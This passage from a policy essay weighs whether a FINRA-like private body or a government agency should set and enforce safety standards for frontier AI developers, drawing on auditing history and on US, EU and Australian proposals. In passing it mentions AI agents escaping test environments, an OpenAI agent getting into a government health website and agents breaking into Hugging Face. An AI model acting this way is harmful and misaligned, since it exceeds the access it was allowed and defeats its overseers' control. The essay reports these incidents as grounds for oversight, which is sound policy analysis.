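Funding doesn't guarantee access to the models either. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that outside testers currently see models at each company's discretion, one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements. It proposes multiyear agreements covering both funding and access, including access to internal models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. A legal duty to give access would bind companies more firmly. The article also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA never had that problem, and solving it would use some of the money and staff that make a private body attractive.

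The hardest objection is that a government without the people to write good rules may also lack the people to recognize bad ones. Judging a standard takes less skill than designing one, but the authority still needs some skill and the will to use it. The Los Angeles Times author suspects that the government has lost its ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. If the authority can't step in, the private body has less reason to be strict.

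The model therefore suits a government that is too weak to do the work itself but strong enough to check a private body's work. The testing center is probably too weak even to do the checking. Strengthening it would make a private body safer to rely on, but at some point would also make that body less necessary.

### A handful of firms

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Auditing is a closer comparison because four firms dominate it.

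Frontier AI developers are few, which makes them easier to check, and an AI body could examine all of them continuously. Thomas notes that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers much more easily than in a group of 12.

Five developers could also join together to resist oversight more easily than 3,200 brokers could. In 2000, for example, the large audit firms stopped the Public Oversight Board's independence reviews by agreeing not to pay for them.

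Punishing a frontier developer would also be harder. If FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. Barring one of five frontier developers could disrupt every business that depends on its models, so the threat would not be credible. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large audit firms remained, and regulators have had an obvious reason to avoid losing another. KPMG continued auditing even after it used the stolen inspection lists. An AI body would need penalties it would be willing to use, such as suspending one model or delaying the release of the next.

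Thomas thinks rivalry would help, because any rule costs some developers more than others, and those with lower costs will want it enforced. That may hold for rules that burden companies unequally, but if a rule costs them all about the same, they all gain from leniency. The large audit firms, for example, gave one another clean reviews even though they competed for clients.

### Disasters too rare to count

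Accounting errors are common enough to show whether regulation is working. Suppose inspectors look at 780 audits, as the PCAOB did in 2025, and find that a fifth of them, or 156, are deficient. If better regulation halves the rate, the next 780 inspections would find about 78 deficient audits, a drop that would almost never happen by chance.

AI catastrophes give far less feedback. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year and a new standard-setter halves it to 1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 82% to 90%. After such a decade, someone who had thought it equally likely that the standard-setter would halve the risk or do nothing would be only about 53% confident that it had worked. Developers could point to the same decade as proof that the rules were unnecessary.

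Thomas draws a different lesson from rare disasters. He wants intervention before release instead of lawsuits afterwards, because the harm could be irreversible and too large for any developer to compensate. This is a good reason to have rules, whether a private standard-setter or an agency writes them, but it doesn't help anyone find out if the rules work.

The best substitute is to count near misses, such as escapes from test environments and safeguards that fail without causing harm. A fall from 100 near misses a year to 50 would be some evidence that safety had improved. But the count depends on how hard developers look, so a careless company could report fewer incidents than a careful one. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended exploring legal protections for companies that report near misses, according to Piper Alderman.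 A regulator could also stage incidents without warning to estimate how many a developer misses. If a developer reported 50 real incidents but caught only half of the staged ones, the true number would probably be nearer 100.

### Tests that experts dispute

Accountants disagreed fiercely about when to record the cost of stock options, but they shared basic conventions for measuring and adding up money that existed long before the SEC. Frontier AI has no equivalent conventions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, two of whose authors held senior AI posts at federal agencies, "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests become outdated as models improve, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the system changes.

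The uncertainty can be large even in a simple test. Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and the model passes by refusing 190 out of 200. With a sample of that size, its true refusal rate could easily be anywhere between 91% and 97%, so it could be letting through 3% of dangerous requests or 9%. The calculation assumes that the 200 requests resemble those a real attacker would make, and experts may disagree about that.

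An industry body could exploit this uncertainty by choosing whichever respectable test its members pass. A public agency would face the same scientific problem but have less reason to pick an easy test. Either could reduce the problem by setting the sample size and margin of error before anyone sees the results.

The Council proposal would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and would have the body state plainly that its early findings are provisional. This suits systems that change often, but a review of processes can miss serious problems, as Deloitte's favorable review of Arthur Andersen did. An AI body should therefore also test some finished models, and treat a bad result as evidence that the developer's processes have failed.

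### Standards that fall behind

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on this index changed 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. The SEC may take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, and at that pace the lead would change almost five times before the decision. The auditors' interim standards lasted far longer than 240 days.

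A duty to protect model weights or report incidents can stay the same for years, even as new models take the lead, but test questions and danger thresholds go out of date much sooner. The law creating a private standard-setter could therefore let it tighten a test immediately but require prior approval to loosen one. Congress could give a public agency the same procedure.

No developer has stayed ahead for long, so each has reason to fear that a rival will overtake it while it waits for a test. This makes common rules more valuable, since they can impose the same wait on everyone. But it also means a developer could gain a lot by delaying a rival's model for seven weeks, which is another reason to keep the standard-setter's members out of decisions about named competitors.

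### Smaller, open and foreign developers

In *Fear Itself*, a post for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use "safety" to keep out competitors. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI than in broking, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance would add little. He also expects would-be competitors and their investors to object to unfair rules during public comment.

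The point about cost may not stay true. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today, and that cost halves every year. In three years the model would cost $125 million to train, and a $50 million compliance program would have risen from 5% of the training cost to 40%. Because Thomas would eventually replace the computing threshold with a test of capabilities, his rules would cover more small companies as training gets cheaper. The supervisor could pay for their tests, but it shouldn't relax the standard, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

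Rules that cost little to follow can also exclude competitors. A standard requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release would in effect ban open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. There might be a good safety reason for the rule, but developers of closed models would gain from it either way, so they should not decide whether to adopt it. Thomas's proposal to let the supervisor write the rules for open-weight models addresses this conflict of interest, provided the private body can't write general rules with the same effect.

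EU competition law also limits how developers can coordinate. Huijts concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that developers may be able to discuss common safety standards if they don't hinder companies from entering or expanding in the market. Coordination to limit output or protect incumbents would be much harder to defend. A US antitrust exemption would not protect developers in Europe, so they would still have to comply with EU law.

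Any American regulator would have difficulty overseeing foreign models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Zhipu's founder argues that security comes from broad access to models, so he is unlikely to submit his voluntarily. Thomas would rely on controlling the cloud companies that serve American businesses, and an agency could do the same.

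The Council on Foreign Relations proposal predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. It would reserve seats on the body for allied governments and public interest groups. Those seats might help, but American companies would still fund the body. A public regulator would start with an advantage because its foreign counterparts could negotiate with another government.

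### Where critics and defenders disagree

Critics and defenders of the model agree more than one might expect. The Washington Examiner piece supports a private body but would "delegate expertise, not sovereignty", with the government approving, rejecting or rewriting binding rules and reviewing serious penalties in advance. The Cato Institute criticizes the FINRA model and also wants the government to make coercive decisions. At the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but opposes making it the whole.

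On paper, Thomas's private body would be only one part of AI regulation, since it covers catastrophic risks and leaves subjects such as job losses and copyright to other laws. But Thomas presents it as part of a political bargain, in which safety advocates get binding rules and industry gets a federal law that overrides state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state laws and passed nothing on the other subjects, the private body would in practice have replaced broader regulation, as Steele fears. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, has a better approach to the states. Meeting the federal standard would satisfy any state rule that is no stricter, and states could still set stricter ones.

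Cato proposes instead several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already has some expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government's testing center would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all the tests. Developers would find it harder to capture several bodies than one.

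But a general-purpose model would need clearance from all of them. If each of four bodies finished on time in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would do so only 66% of the time. The bodies would also compete for the same few engineers. Some dangers would fall under more than one body. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so each body could have thought the other was responsible. Separate expert teams inside one organization would keep most of the benefit without these problems.

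The Council paper instead divides the work by function. Industry money would not fund the work of defining "safe", and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This removes the most direct conflicts of interest but leaves open who would supply neutral funding every year and who would force a developer to act on a bad result.

The Washington Examiner piece, whose author works for the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. ARI's blueprint would allow nine years. Expiry gives Congress a reason to re-examine a body that has become a cartel. But five years without a catastrophe would prove very little, and developers could escape the rules by blocking a single renewal vote. It would be safer to require a review every five years and keep the rules in force unless Congress repealed them.

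The same piece suggests starting voluntarily, as the securities industry did. It notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, 45 years after the law that allowed for the NASD. That delay is a reason to set an end date for any voluntary phase.

### A government body that writes the standards

TechCentral reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would avoid the private nondelegation problem, and no developer would vote on its rules.

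A government AI agency would not remove the industry's influence. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that was short of engineers would be tempted to let developers' staff approve their employers' models. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing for other reasons. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that one licensing body couldn't cover all the risks of a general-purpose technology, would concentrate too much power and would attract political pressure. These are good arguments against a broad license, and they apply equally to a private body that could keep models off the market. They apply much less to an agency limited to a few catastrophic risks.

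Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline on October 7, 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. Developers would have to give testers access and report serious incidents, including losses of control.

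This would fill the main gap in SB 53, because developers would no longer choose the standards for their own safeguards. But the outline leaves a lot open. According to the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, its introduction says models should not be released before an audit, but its section on audits doesn't clearly make that a condition. Cato also notes that NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and fears that compulsory ones would turn into a licensing system and burden smaller companies. Companies trust NIST partly because it works closely with industry, and it might lose some of that trust as a regulator. Having NIST draft the standards and another agency enforce them would limit that loss.

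Testing by a public body is ineffective without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that requires the government's center to evaluate models before release, but lets developers release a model if the center misses its deadline. If developers released 20 models a year and the center could evaluate only ten on time, half would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Even after completing an evaluation, the center would have no power to block a release.

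Under the plan Australia announced on November 10, 2026, a new regulator would enforce rules for frontier AI companies with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The law firm Piper Alderman lists six duties for these companies: keep models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. The government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover, what an evaluation must include or how large the penalties will be.

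The security duty covers development as well as use, so it could apply to models that a company runs only internally. Huijts finds that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. But the duty to publish a framework could have the same weakness as SB 53 if Australia lets each company choose its own thresholds. Whether the plan is stricter will depend on what the standards require the frameworks to contain.

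Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new US agency whose wider job includes safety testing, competition and data protection. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies will miss problems in the cloud, search and app markets on which AI depends. An agency that also had to protect competition would be less likely to let safety rules shut out rivals. But creating it would take a much larger law than those Congress has already struggled to pass. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, none of the federal proposals for mandatory rules had become law by late November, while Illinois had already provided for yearly independent audits from 2028.

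In the United States, the choice between a public and a private standard-setter depends largely on hiring and political control. A private body can more easily offer the pay needed to hire engineers. Its board is also harder for a president to replace, although the president can still dismiss whoever supervises it. A body like the PCAOB would have the same hiring advantage without giving developers votes, but it would lack the political protection because its supervisor could replace the board. Countries that already employ capable testers and have regulators their governments can't easily dismiss would gain less from a private body and face the same risk of capture.
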